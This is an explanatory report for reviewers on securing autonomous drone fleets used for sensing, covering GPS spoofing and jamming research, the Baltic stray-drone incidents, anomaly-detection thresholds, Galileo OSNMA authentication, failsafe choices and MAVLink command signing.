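# Security and governance of autonomous drone fleets used for sensing

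## What a drone fleet is and what it depends on

A drone fleet is a group of uncrewed aircraft that one organisation runs as a single operation, with shared software, supervision and data. Electricity companies use fleets to inspect power lines, police and fire services send drones to emergencies ahead of their crews, and armies use them to watch a front. The drones do most of the flying by themselves. A supervisor watches several of them and steps in when something goes wrong, often with none of the drones in sight (regulators call this flight beyond visual line of sight). Some fleets are also swarms, whose drones adjust their flight to one another without a central controller. In other fleets, the drones may fly separate routes from a central plan.

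Before such a fleet goes to work, a reviewer, such as a city's safety officer, an insurer, an aviation regulator or a military buyer, has to decide whether to trust it. That decision is harder because most of what can go wrong lies outside the aircraft, in signals, networks, servers and suppliers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 424,516 active non-recreational small drones on its register at the end of 2025 and forecasts 457,437 for 2026. The register lists aircraft individually, so it is hard to tell how many fly in fleets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation article *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that over 1,000 public safety agencies obtained the FAA waivers needed for such programs between April 2025 and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 in the previous seven years. An agency may hold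 a waiver for some time before it flies any drones.

Military use is on a much larger scale. President Zelensky has said that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, counting drones of every type (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The amount of video analysed is a better measure of sensing. Kyiv says its detection software analyses more than 100,000 battlefield video streams a month (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*).

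### Two fleets of twenty drones

Suppose a city runs 20 drones that inspect power lines, and the nearest one is diverted when an emergency call comes in. If each drone flies three hours a day, the fleet flies 60 hours a day. In preliminary results from the FAA's survey of operators for 2025, the average non-recreational flight lasted 24 minutes. At that length, the fleet would make 150 flights a day, or seven or eight per drone. Operators in the survey with more than two registered drones reported an average of 341 non-recreational flights for the whole year, a total the city would pass on its third day.

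At this volume, even rare failures happen regularly. If one flight in a thousand lost its radio connection, a hypothetical rate, the city would see it happen about once a week. If every camera ran for the whole flight, the fleet would record 60 hours of video a day, enough to occupy seven or eight people for full eight-hour shifts. No city will pay for that, so software will choose the few minutes that a person sees. The reviewer therefore has to assess how the software selects footage as well as how the drones fly.

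Sterling Heights, Michigan, launches drones from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds and has used them to find fleeing suspects, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). That leaves almost no time for a person to inspect the aircraft, so the pre-flight checks have to be automated.

The second fleet is the same size and has the same three hours, but an army flies it to watch a stretch of front. Its video goes into a shared digital map of the battlefield, as Ukrainian drone video goes into a system named DELTA. Unlike the city's fleet, it faces an enemy that tries to bring it down every day. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months, nearly 125,000 of them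 multirotors, the familiar type with several propellers. Losing a drone is routine for an army, whereas a city would investigate it as an incident. The army must also assume that the enemy may now hold the wreck and any data on it.

### From the camera to the engineer

During an inspection, one of the city's drones photographs a cracked insulator, the piece of glass or ceramic that holds a live wire away from its pylon. The photograph has to pass through several machines, which different companies may own, before it can lead to a repair.

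Besides its camera, the drone carries gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure how it turns and speeds up, often a barometer for height, and a satellite receiver for position and time. The flight computer reads all of these sensors. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a common split, in which an onboard computer processes the sensor data and makes the flight decisions while a separate controller keeps the aircraft stable and on its path. This report uses "flight computer" for both. In the city's fleet, the flight computer also labels each photograph with a position and a time. The label matters as much as the picture, because a sharp image of a cracked insulator with the wrong coordinates would send the repair crew to an undamaged pylon.

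The drone then sends the photograph by radio. The command link carries orders up to the drone and its status back down, and video often shares the same band or connection. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists the options for this link as direct radio or Wi-Fi at short range, the mobile phone network or a satellite farther out, or a mesh in which the drones relay for one another. Each option makes the fleet depend on something else. If the city uses the mobile network, for example, an outage at the phone company cuts it off from its drones. When the link fails, a failsafe makes the drone hover, fly home or land, depending on how someone configured it beforehand.

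The ground station, at the other end of the link, is the computer and radio from which people direct the drones. The supervisor uses it to monitor positions, battery levels and live video, set routes, and take manual control when needed. A fault in this computer can endanger every drone it directs, up to 20 in the city's case.

The photograph goes from the ground station to a cloud service, which stores it, runs detection software on it and sends the result to whoever needs it. Some fleets do part of this computing on servers close to the drones, which is called edge computing. This shortens the delay, but *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that it also gives attackers another target, the channel to those servers.

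The last step belongs to the user, an engineer at the power company who opens a report that afternoon and sees a red box around an insulator. The engineer has never seen the drone and orders a repair relying on five earlier steps (sensor, flight computer, command link, ground station and cloud service), any of which could have gone wrong.

An emergency call uses the same parts, but it starts at the other end, with a dispatcher who sends the drone an address. Speed also matters more. An accurate power-line photograph can arrive a day late without harm, whereas a picture of a burning house is of little use if it arrives after the fire engine. A reviewer who asks only whether the system is reliable will miss that the two jobs tolerate different failures.

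All of this runs on a battery, and heavy encryption or attack-detection software uses energy that would otherwise keep the drone in the air. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* calls this a resource–security paradox. The loss of flight time may be tolerable. If protection shortened the city's average flight from 24 minutes to 23, the fleet would need about 157 flights a day instead of 150 to cover the same hours. But a small drone also has a small processor, which cannot run some defences that work on an airliner or in an office.

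### Position, identity and traffic

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo let a receiver calculate its position and the time. The receiver does this by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites whose orbits are known. Sharifi and colleagues write that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside permitted airspace and fly home. Flying home is a common failsafe, but it depends on a signal that is faint and, for civilian users, unencrypted.

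Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. The flight computer starts from a known position and adds up every turn and acceleration since. Measurement errors add up too. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*, so an error of one hundredth of a metre per second squared puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Inertial sensors can therefore cover a short gap in satellite reception, but cheap ones alone are not accurate enough for a 24-minute flight.

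Remote ID is a broadcast of a drone's identity and position. Airliners use a different broadcast, which regulators discourage for small drones because thousands of them would crowd the frequency. In the United States, the FAA requires drones with Remote ID equipment to transmit at all times and confines those without it to designated flying sites. Police officers and other operators can use the broadcast to identify a drone overhead, but people disagree about how far to trust it.

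Drone traffic management is meant to keep low-flying drones apart without a human controller talking to each one. The FAA and NASA lead its development. Private service suppliers would collect and exchange Remote ID data and airspace restrictions, and operators would plan their flights around one another. Parts of this system are still planned. In their diagram of the system, Sharifi and colleagues mark several of the data links as envisioned. The city's reviewer should therefore ask which of these services currently exist over the city.

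### Who decides what

A drone fleet can be autonomous in some decisions and not in others. Asking whether a person or the software makes each of four decisions is therefore more useful than calling the whole fleet autonomous, as manufacturers tend to do.

- Route: a pilot steers; or a supervisor draws the path and the drone follows it; or the supervisor marks an area and software works out the paths; or software also decides when to launch and where to go.
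- Avoidance: a person watches for obstacles and other aircraft; or software warns and the person reacts; or the drone swerves by itself and reports afterwards.
- What to record: a person starts, stops and points the camera; or the drone photographs a list of objects that someone approved in advance; or it records throughout and software picks what to keep; or software turns the camera towards whatever it rates as interesting.
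- What to do with a finding: a person looks at the raw images and judges; or software marks possible findings and a person confirms them; or software acts on its own finding, for instance by ordering a repair or sending a second drone.

A fleet can be highly autonomous in one respect and barely autonomous in another. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones for which an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion, among the first to use the method systematically, doubled its deliveries within a month. It also states that flying without GPS makes the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, and credits secure communications with keeping them on course. The claim of invulnerability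 is hard to accept as written, because the drones would then depend on a radio connection instead of satellites.

The city's software initially plans routes and avoids collisions within corridors that the supervisor has approved. On inspections, the drones photograph a fixed list of pylons, software marks possible damage, and an engineer confirms it. On emergency calls, a dispatcher chooses the destination, the supervisor points the camera, and the crew on the ground decides what to do. In the military fleet, a commander chooses the area, software plans the flights and marks objects in the video, and an analyst confirms each mark before it is added to the shared map. Moving any of these decisions from a person to software changes the harm an error can cause. A routing error may drop a drone on a road, whereas a wrong finding may send armed police to the wrong door even if the drones fly correctly.

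### What an attack breaks

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered it, and availability means that the service works when its users need it. For an aircraft it helps to add control, because a stolen drone can hit somebody as well as expose data.

| Attack | What happens | What breaks first | What the city would notice |
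|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A stronger signal drowns out the real one | Availability | A lost link or position, at once |
| Spoofing | A receiver accepts a false signal as real | Integrity of what the drone takes as its position or surroundings | Perhaps nothing until a drone is off its route |
| Data tampering | Someone alters what the fleet senses, sends or stores | Integrity of the findings | Perhaps nothing until a crew arrives at a sound pylon |
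| Interception | Someone reads video or status reports on their way | Confidentiality | Usually nothing |
| Hijacking | Someone takes control from the rightful operator | Control | A drone that ignores its supervisor |

A single attack can damage more than one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An intruder between the drone and the ground station can read, change or block the video, and false position signals can end a mission just as jamming can. Rout and Kumar sort 40 published kinds of attack on civilian drones and mark many of them as damaging more than one property. A count of the marks in their table shows 29 attacks on integrity, 27 on availability and only 12 on confidentiality. The table covers kinds of attack that researchers have described, so these counts do not measure how often working fleets are attacked. They do suggest that reviewers should be suspicious of integrity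 in particular, because people notice when drones stop flying, but a fleet that keeps flying and delivers wrong findings may look healthy for weeks.

### Who attacks, and what they want

For the city, the nearest attacker may be someone on the ground who wants the drone gone, such as a suspect it is following or a resident who objects to a camera over the garden. Both want only to stop the drone from operating and don't care about its data. Criminals after money can sell the footage, or lock the city out of its ground station and demand payment.

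Foreign intelligence services and enemy armies are more patient. Rout and Kumar name espionage and sabotage as uses for intercepted drone communications. A spy wants the fleet to keep working undisturbed because its inspection images provide a survey of the power grid, while a saboteur wants the fleet to fail when it is most needed. An enemy may want to blind the reconnaissance fleet, learn from its video what the other side has seen, or put false information on the shared map.

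Encryption on the radio link does not stop insiders, because they already have a valid login. An employee may misuse that access out of a grievance, for a bribe, or from curiosity about a neighbour. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* groups captured drones with insider threats, because in a swarm whose members trust one another, anyone who extracts the secret keys from one captured aircraft can pose as a member. The same survey lists hidden changes to hardware in the supply chain. A manufacturer, or a government with power over one, could use them to reach every drone of a model at once, whether to spy in peacetime or to cause disruption in a crisis.

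Rout and Kumar observe that authorities have few means to enforce a temporary flight ban when a drone does not comply, whether an intruder has taken it over or its rightful operator intends to ignore the ban.

Drones often fail without being attacked. Their radio links commonly share frequencies with household Wi-Fi, which can cause interference, and their batteries can fail. A crash looks much the same whatever the cause. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* treats the difference between sabotage and mechanical failure as legally pivotal, and argues for tamper-resistant logs that investigators can use afterwards. The city has to arrange for these logs before the first flight, because no one can later recover data the drone didn't record.

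## Checking whether a fleet knows where it is

The city's drones rely on position data to follow their routes, take their photographs and fly home. The reviewer needs to know how easily someone could introduce errors into that data, and whether a drone would detect them in time.

### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

*First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the travel time of a signal from a Galileo satellite directly overhead to the ground as about 77 milliseconds. At the speed of light, that is about 23,000 kilometres. The signal arrives weaker than the background radio noise, and a receiver can detect it only because its software already contains the signal's pattern. A jammer on the ground is thousands of times closer, so it needs little power to drown out the satellite.

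Spoofing also requires the attacker to know what the real signal looks like. A civilian satellite signal contains a navigation message, which gives the satellite's orbit and clock, and a ranging code, which is a pattern whose arrival time lets the receiver calculate its distance from the satellite. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated distance by 30 metres. The operators publish the format of both parts so that anyone can build a receiver, and the older civilian signals contain nothing that proves their origin. Galan-Figueras and colleagues describe both parts as largely predictable, so an attacker can produce a convincing copy. Armies encrypt their own satellite signals, which are very hard to forge without the key.

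Unlike a jammed receiver, a spoofed one gives no sign that anything is wrong. It may also report the wrong time, which makes the timestamps on the photographs and in the flight log unreliable and any crash harder to investigate.

### What researchers have done to real drones

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed their own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone, an unmodified Hornet Mini about 1.5 metres long, was hovering about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that once the receiver accepted the false signal, the position it gave began to move. The flight controller corrected for this apparent drift by flying the aircraft the opposite way.

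In the last three captures, the drone dropped because its GPS receiver was falsely reporting a climb. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but it still used GPS for vertical speed, and the false speed affected its height estimate. A supplier could truthfully tell the city that its aircraft gets height from a barometer, and the aircraft could still have the same weakness. The reviewer should ask for a list of everything the flight computer takes from the satellite receiver, including speed and time.

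The researchers briefly controlled the drone in three dimensions, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone with such equipment is not difficult, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker has to know where the aircraft really is and how its autopilot will respond. Published accounts differ on the distance. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) gives about a kilometre, while a later article by the same laboratory, Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives about half a kilometre. The 620 metres in the technical account is probably the most reliable figure. The result applies to one hovering aircraft at short range. The university announced plans to test a moving drone from ten kilometres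 away the following year.

Ten years later, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPS spoofing alone could control the movements of popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel, which also carried other navigation aids. The researchers sent false signals over the air in a controlled chamber and concluded that such drones remain vulnerable, but that a complete takeover requires careful adjustment of the false signal in real time. This matches the 2012 result, but on newer and much more common aircraft. A chamber has no wind, traffic or tall buildings, however, so the experiment does not show how often an attack on a moving drone would succeed over the city's streets.

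Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could build spoofing equipment like theirs from scratch within a year, and that this was orders of magnitude harder than building a jammer. They also warned that much cruder forged signals could confuse a commercial drone without steering it. The number of capable people must be higher now, since software has replaced much of the specialised hardware. Jamming and crude spoofing are still the more likely threats to the city, because its nearest attackers only want the drone gone and can achieve that by confusing it.

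### Iran and the RQ-170

The capture that made drone spoofing famous is much weaker evidence. In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170, a US surveillance drone operated by the CIA. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its American operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that used GPS to fly back to its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran then supplied false coordinates so that the drone landed in Iran instead.

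Shepard and colleagues call these claims highly questionable, because the aircraft should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. Some experts have replied that it might have switched to civilian GPS when the military signals failed, but whether it could do so depends on a design decision that the United States has not made public. Aeronautical engineers also object that the RQ-170 relied mainly on inertial navigation for its flight path. US officials acknowledged losing control of the aircraft and said they had no indication that hostile fire had brought it down. Iran showed the aircraft almost undamaged, but some US officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

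The United States lost control of the drone, and Iran ended up with it. Spoofing or a technical fault could explain the loss. The White Sands test adds little support to Iran's account because the drone in that test used civilian signals. Iran holds the aircraft that carried the recordings that might settle the question.

The story is still a useful scenario for the city's reviewer. Many civilian drones do have the failsafe the engineer described, and when one of them loses its command link, it relies on satellite navigation while its supervisor can no longer correct it.

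### The drones that strayed into the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian drones headed for targets in Russia repeatedly came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They were strike drones, so these incidents are evidence about navigation, not sensing.

The incident with the largest political consequences happened on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot in Rezekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty oil tanks and injured nobody. Latvia's prime minister said that the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on 10 May, as Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. The same day, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had sent the drones and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting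 Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia".

Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses the tactic. The admission is good evidence of whose drones they were, because a government has little reason to admit falsely that it hit a friendly country. It is weaker evidence that Russia was responsible, since Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia.

Estonia has published the fullest count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One of them struck the chimney of the Auvere power plant in March, and a Romanian air defence aircraft destroyed another in May. The true number may be higher, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only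 intermittently. Authorities found wreckage near Aakre in August and still do not know when that drone crossed the border.

Herem named two groups of possible causes: human or technical error in setting the drones' routes, and electronic interference or physical damage from Russian air defences. There is no confirmed explanation for a drone that entered Estonia near Krabi on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night, and that one of the alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

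The count is not enough to tell these causes apart. Herem noted that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia during the period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. Either occasional route errors or interference that most of the drones withstood could explain that share. Herem sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonia, and the surviving parts have provided no evidence against it. This supports the view that the drones strayed by accident, but it does not identify the cause.

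Satellite interference in the region is well established. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including civil aviation, experience daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, especially around the Baltic Sea and in a few other regions. This makes Ukraine's explanation plausible for many of the drones but does not establish what happened to any particular one.

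"Electronic warfare" also includes jamming, which alone might be enough to send a drone off course. The cheap inertial sensor in the earlier example, 18 metres off after a minute, would be about 65 kilometres off after an hour. Long-range drones may well have better sensors and other aids, but a jammed one could still drift into the wrong country without anyone choosing its destination. The public evidence does not show how many of the drones Russia spoofed, how many it only jammed, and how many had a bad route or a broken part.

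### Comparing the satellite position with a prediction

A flight computer can check each satellite position before using it. Many drones run a Kalman filter, a calculation that predicts where the aircraft should be from its last estimated position and its inertial sensors, and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, in *SemperFi*, write that most drones have a GPS failsafe built on a filter of this kind. The standard test asks whether the measurement is too far from the prediction for ordinary error to explain:

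d² = (y − ŷ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − ŷ)

- y is the measurement, a column of numbers such as the north, east and height coordinates from the satellite receiver.
- ŷ is the filter's prediction of those same numbers, made before the measurement arrives.
- y − ŷ is the discrepancy between them.
- S is the covariance matrix of the discrepancy when everything is working. Its diagonal holds the variance (the standard deviation squared) in each direction, and its other entries describe how errors in different directions vary together. It includes the uncertainty of both the prediction and the receiver.
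- The raised T turns the column into a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, so the product is a single number.

The result, d², is a squared distance measured in units of expected error instead of metres. A 12-metre discrepancy is alarming for a receiver that is normally accurate to one metre, but unremarkable for one that is normally accurate to ten.

In one dimension, the formula reduces to the discrepancy squared, divided by the discrepancy's variance. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.8 metres and the receiver has one of 2.4 metres. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 3.24 + 5.76 = 9, so the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 3 metres. A discrepancy of 12 metres then gives d² = (12/3)² = 16.

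Whether a d² of 16 should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the city can tolerate. If the errors are normally distributed, ordinary error pushes d² above about 10.8 once in 1,000 checks and above about 23.9 once in a million. The 12-metre discrepancy therefore exceeds the first threshold but not the second. The table assumes one independent check a second and all 20 drones in the air.

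| False-alarm rate per check | Threshold for d² | Discrepancy needed to trip it | False alarms per hour, 20 drones | Chance that one check catches a true 12 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.8 | 9.9 m | 72 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 23.9 | 14.7 m | 0.072 | 19% |

At the lower threshold, the supervisor would get more than one false alarm a minute and would soon ignore them all. At the higher threshold, a false alarm would come about every 14 hours of full-fleet flying. But as the last column shows, a single check at the higher threshold would usually miss a 12-metre error, because ordinary noise sometimes adds to a false offset and sometimes hides part of it.

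The city can use both thresholds. The lower one could make the flight computer check another sensor, such as the camera, without disturbing anyone, while the higher one triggers a failsafe. A fleet can also compare alarms between aircraft. With 20 drones in the air, the chance that at least three trip the lower threshold by accident in the same second is roughly one in a million, or about one false alarm in ten days of continuous flying. Three simultaneous alarms in one neighbourhood would therefore be good evidence of interference. Comparing alarms does not help when only one drone is targeted, and alarms within a swarm may not be independent, because one aircraft's position error can spread to others.

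These rates are accurate only if the assumptions behind them hold. Near tall buildings, satellite signals reflect off walls, and large errors become more common than the bell curve predicts. Shepard and colleagues point out that some detection methods have trouble telling such reflections from spoofing, particularly when the receiver is moving. Errors also persist from one second to the next, so false alarms tend to cluster. Using three coordinates instead of one also raises the thresholds to about 16.3 and 30.7, so a 12-metre discrepancy in a single direction would no longer trigger even the lower one.

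The reviewer can test the supplier's false-alarm rate against flight records. The city's fleet flies a total of 60 hours a day, which makes 216,000 checks at one per second. At one false alarm per million checks, the fleet would take about 46 days to produce ten, so a supplier who quotes that rate after a weekend of trials has calculated it rather than measured it.

The prediction also has to be independent of the satellite receiver. An ordinary filter corrects itself with every position it accepts, so if it has already accepted false ones, its prediction contains part of the same error. The city should require a second estimate that runs for a time without satellite corrections. A drone that detects an attack still needs to find its position. Sathaye and LaMountain's team say existing detection methods cannot recover from a stealthy attack, and they designed a single-antenna receiver to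 find the genuine signals again and estimate the true location.

### Authenticated signals

Galileo is the first satellite navigation system with an operational service that lets civilian receivers check where a navigation message came from. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), began on 24 July 2025. Galileo uses a secret key to compute short codes, called tags, from the navigation message. It broadcasts the tags first and the key later, so a forger cannot compute a valid tag in time. A receiver stores the message and its tag, then checks them when the key arrives.

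The service is free and covers the whole world. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets a minimum level at which a user anywhere should have tags for at least four satellites, the number needed for a position, in at least 95% of 30-second intervals over a year. A 24-minute flight contains 48 such intervals, so at exactly that level, two or three per flight would fall short on average. Actual performance may well be better, since ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) puts coverage close to 100%. Neither figure accounts for buildings that block the sky or nearby jammers.

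Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, adds almost no weight to a small drone. The European Space Agency writes that many receivers need only a software change, provided that they already process Galileo's navigation message. A receiver that uses GPS alone does not, so the city should check this before it buys a drone. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that a future version will also authenticate GPS navigation data. Since December 2025, the tachographs in new trucks and buses in the EU have had to support the service, but the same article lists drone navigation among the uses that are still emerging.

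The wait for the first authenticated position is a larger drawback. According to the European Union, a receiver that already holds the necessary keys gets one within 130 seconds in 95% of cases. A receiver with only the public key may need 300 seconds, and one that has to collect all its keys from the satellites may need up to six hours. A police drone that leaves its dock in 20 seconds could therefore spend nearly the first two minutes of its flight relying on unauthenticated positions. The city could avoid most of this delay by keeping the keys loaded and the receivers running in docks with a clear view of the sky, and it should require this in the contract.

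The more serious limitation is that OSNMA authenticates the navigation message but not the ranging code, so a receiver can verify that the orbit data came from Galileo and still measure a false distance. ESA reports that in outdoor trials in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from maliciously modified ones. This result only shows protection against tampering with the message. OSNMA also does not protect against jamming.

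ESA's article describes authentication as critical where safety is a priority, but the European Union's terms restrict OSNMA to uses in which a failure could not injure anyone, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. The Union does not certify receivers for OSNMA and leaves correct implementation to manufacturers. A drone over a street can injure someone, so the city may use OSNMA as one check among several but cannot base its safety case on it.

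Galileo is preparing a second service, the Signal Authentication Service, to protect the ranging signal as well. Its operators had planned to encrypt the signal used for this service on nearly all their satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). In September 2026, Galan-Figueras and colleagues found only two satellites transmitting the encrypted signal, with at most one visible at a time. With a single satellite, they could obtain authenticated time at a fixed antenna whose position they already knew, but not an authenticated position for a moving receiver. Even in their fastest arrangement, the authentication came 10 seconds late and repeated every 30 seconds. A reviewer who finds this service in a supplier's brochure in 2026 should treat it as planned rather than available.

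The military fleet can also use Galileo's Public Regulated Service if its government has access to it. The service encrypts its signals, authenticates both data and ranging in real time, and requires certified receivers. It is better protected against interference than any other Galileo service, but it can still be jammed.

### Antennas, inertial sensors and cameras

A receiver with several antennas can estimate the direction from which each signal arrives. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so a set of signals all coming from one direction near the ground is suspicious. The receiver can then reduce its sensitivity in that direction. Of these defences, only this one helps against jamming by preserving the real signal. Galan-Figueras and colleagues warn that such methods often require extra hardware or sophisticated algorithms and cannot always identify a subtle forgery with certainty.

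Extra antennas matter little on an airliner, but on a small drone they compete with the battery and camera for weight, space and power. Like heavy encryption, they reduce flight time, which might be worthwhile for drones that fly over crowds but not for those that inspect rural lines. Monitoring the strength of received signals needs fewer resources and exposes jamming and crude forgeries, but Shepard and colleagues warn that it will not usually reveal a forgery only slightly stronger than the real signal.

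The drones already carry inertial sensors, which jamming and spoofing of satellite signals do not directly affect. Even the cheap sensor from the earlier example drifts by only 4.5 metres in the 30 seconds between authenticated OSNMA messages, so it can cover that gap. To cover a whole inspection, the city would need much better sensors, which cost and weigh more.

A drone can use a camera to estimate its movement over the ground, or to find its position by matching images against a stored map. Movement estimates still accumulate error, though usually more slowly than those from cheap inertial sensors. Most sensing drones carry a suitable camera, so the main additional requirements are a faster processor, the energy to run it and an up-to-date map. Darkness, fog, snow and open water can make both methods fail. An emergency drone may have to fly in any of these conditions, and its main camera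 may be pointing at a fire when navigation requires a view of the ground.

Camera navigation suits power-line inspection unusually well because the electricity company already knows the coordinates of every pylon and the drones are there to photograph them. If a pylon appears in the picture when the satellite position places the drone over an empty field, either the position or the map is wrong. The same comparison helps catch photographs labelled with the wrong location, which could send a repair crew to the wrong pylon even when the error was too small to endanger the aircraft.

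The city's most sensible package in 2026 is probably a receiver that uses both GPS and Galileo with authentication, the inertial sensors it already has, and camera navigation as an independent check. Better antennas would come next, on the routes where losing satellite signals would be most dangerous. The military fleet has to reverse this order because it should expect satellite reception to fail. Navigation without satellites is therefore a basic requirement, and it is one reason armies want more autonomy on board.

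Shepard and colleagues proposed testing a drone's whole navigation system instead of its parts. A laboratory would run four set attack scenarios, and the system would pass if each attack either had no effect on it or was detected. They wanted to require this test for non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms). The Hornet Mini they had captured weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would have exempted it. The city can require the test in its contract for every drone it buys, whatever the weight.

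### What the drone should do when its position is in doubt

Holding position, which seems the most cautious response, requires a trustworthy position estimate. The Hornet Mini was hovering automatically when the researchers took over its receiver, and the corrections it made to stay in place moved it. A useful hold therefore has to exclude the satellite receiver and rely on the camera and inertial sensors. Holding gives the flight computer time to compare its sources and the supervisor time to look at the video. Without a camera fix, that time is short, because a cheap inertial sensor's error reaches the width of a city street in about a minute.

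Returning home takes the drone out of the affected area and brings it back intact, but with ordinary settings it depends on the positioning signal that is in doubt. Over short distances, a drone can return using inertial sensors alone. A drone 1.2 kilometres from its dock, flying at 10 metres per second, would take two minutes and could be 72 metres off on arrival, which is close enough for a camera to find the dock but too far for a blind landing. It would also need enough room around its corridor to drift that far without hitting anything.

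Landing immediately limits how far the aircraft can stray. It is the best choice over an empty field but may be the worst over a motorway or a crowd. The drone should use a camera or distance sensor to confirm that the ground is clear, and it should descend without relying on height or speed readings from satellite navigation. If a drone from the military fleet lands in the wrong place, the enemy may capture it and its data, so a commander may prefer to risk flying it back.

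The city's flights need different settings. On a rural inspection, the drone could hold for up to 30 seconds without satellite navigation, continue home if the camera recovers a reliable position, and otherwise land in the nearest clear spot away from the line. On an emergency call in the centre, it would do better to fly by camera to one of several rooftops the city had surveyed beforehand. The flight computer should mark the position of every photograph from the doubtful period as unreliable and keep the raw satellite and inertial readings for investigators.

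The supervisor can also take manual control, but interference over a neighbourhood may affect several drones at once, and one person cannot fly them all. Each aircraft therefore needs to be able to respond without help. The acceptance test should include losing satellite navigation and the command link together, because a nearby jammer may cause both losses, and a failsafe for losing one may depend on the other still working.

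## Checking who can command the aircraft

A drone with reliable position data can still be dangerous if it accepts commands from someone other than its operator. The city protects against such hijacking with a command link that lets the drone verify messages before executing them.

### What an order has to prove

When the supervisor orders a drone back to its dock, the flight computer needs to check three things before the drone carries out the order. The order must have come from the city's ground station, nobody can have altered it on the way, and it can't be an old order that somebody recorded and resent.

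Encryption keeps outsiders from reading an order, but it does not prove that the order is unaltered or recent. With some common methods, someone can change the order by altering the encrypted message, even without being able to read it. A recording of yesterday's order still decrypts correctly today if the key is the same. An outdated method may not even keep the message secret. Sharifi and colleagues describe a study in which Rodday's team found that a drone's Wi-Fi link used an encryption scheme with well-known weaknesses, and showed that an attacker could insert orders. The remedy is modern encryption that also authenticates each message.

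Many drones and ground stations communicate using MAVLink, a message format with optional signing. Both ends hold the same secret key. The sender uses the key, the message and a timestamp to compute a 48-bit signature, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* also requires the receiver to discard a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last one from the same source, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. Guessing one of the roughly 281 trillion possible signatures at 1,000 attempts a second would take thousands of years, so the key and the settings are much more likely weak points.

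Even a correctly signed order can arrive too late to be safe. If a congested network delays a landing order by 40 seconds and no newer order arrives first, the drone will still accept it under the one-minute rule. At 10 metres per second, the drone would have flown another 400 metres by then and might be over a road. The city should therefore ask for urgent orders to expire within a few seconds.

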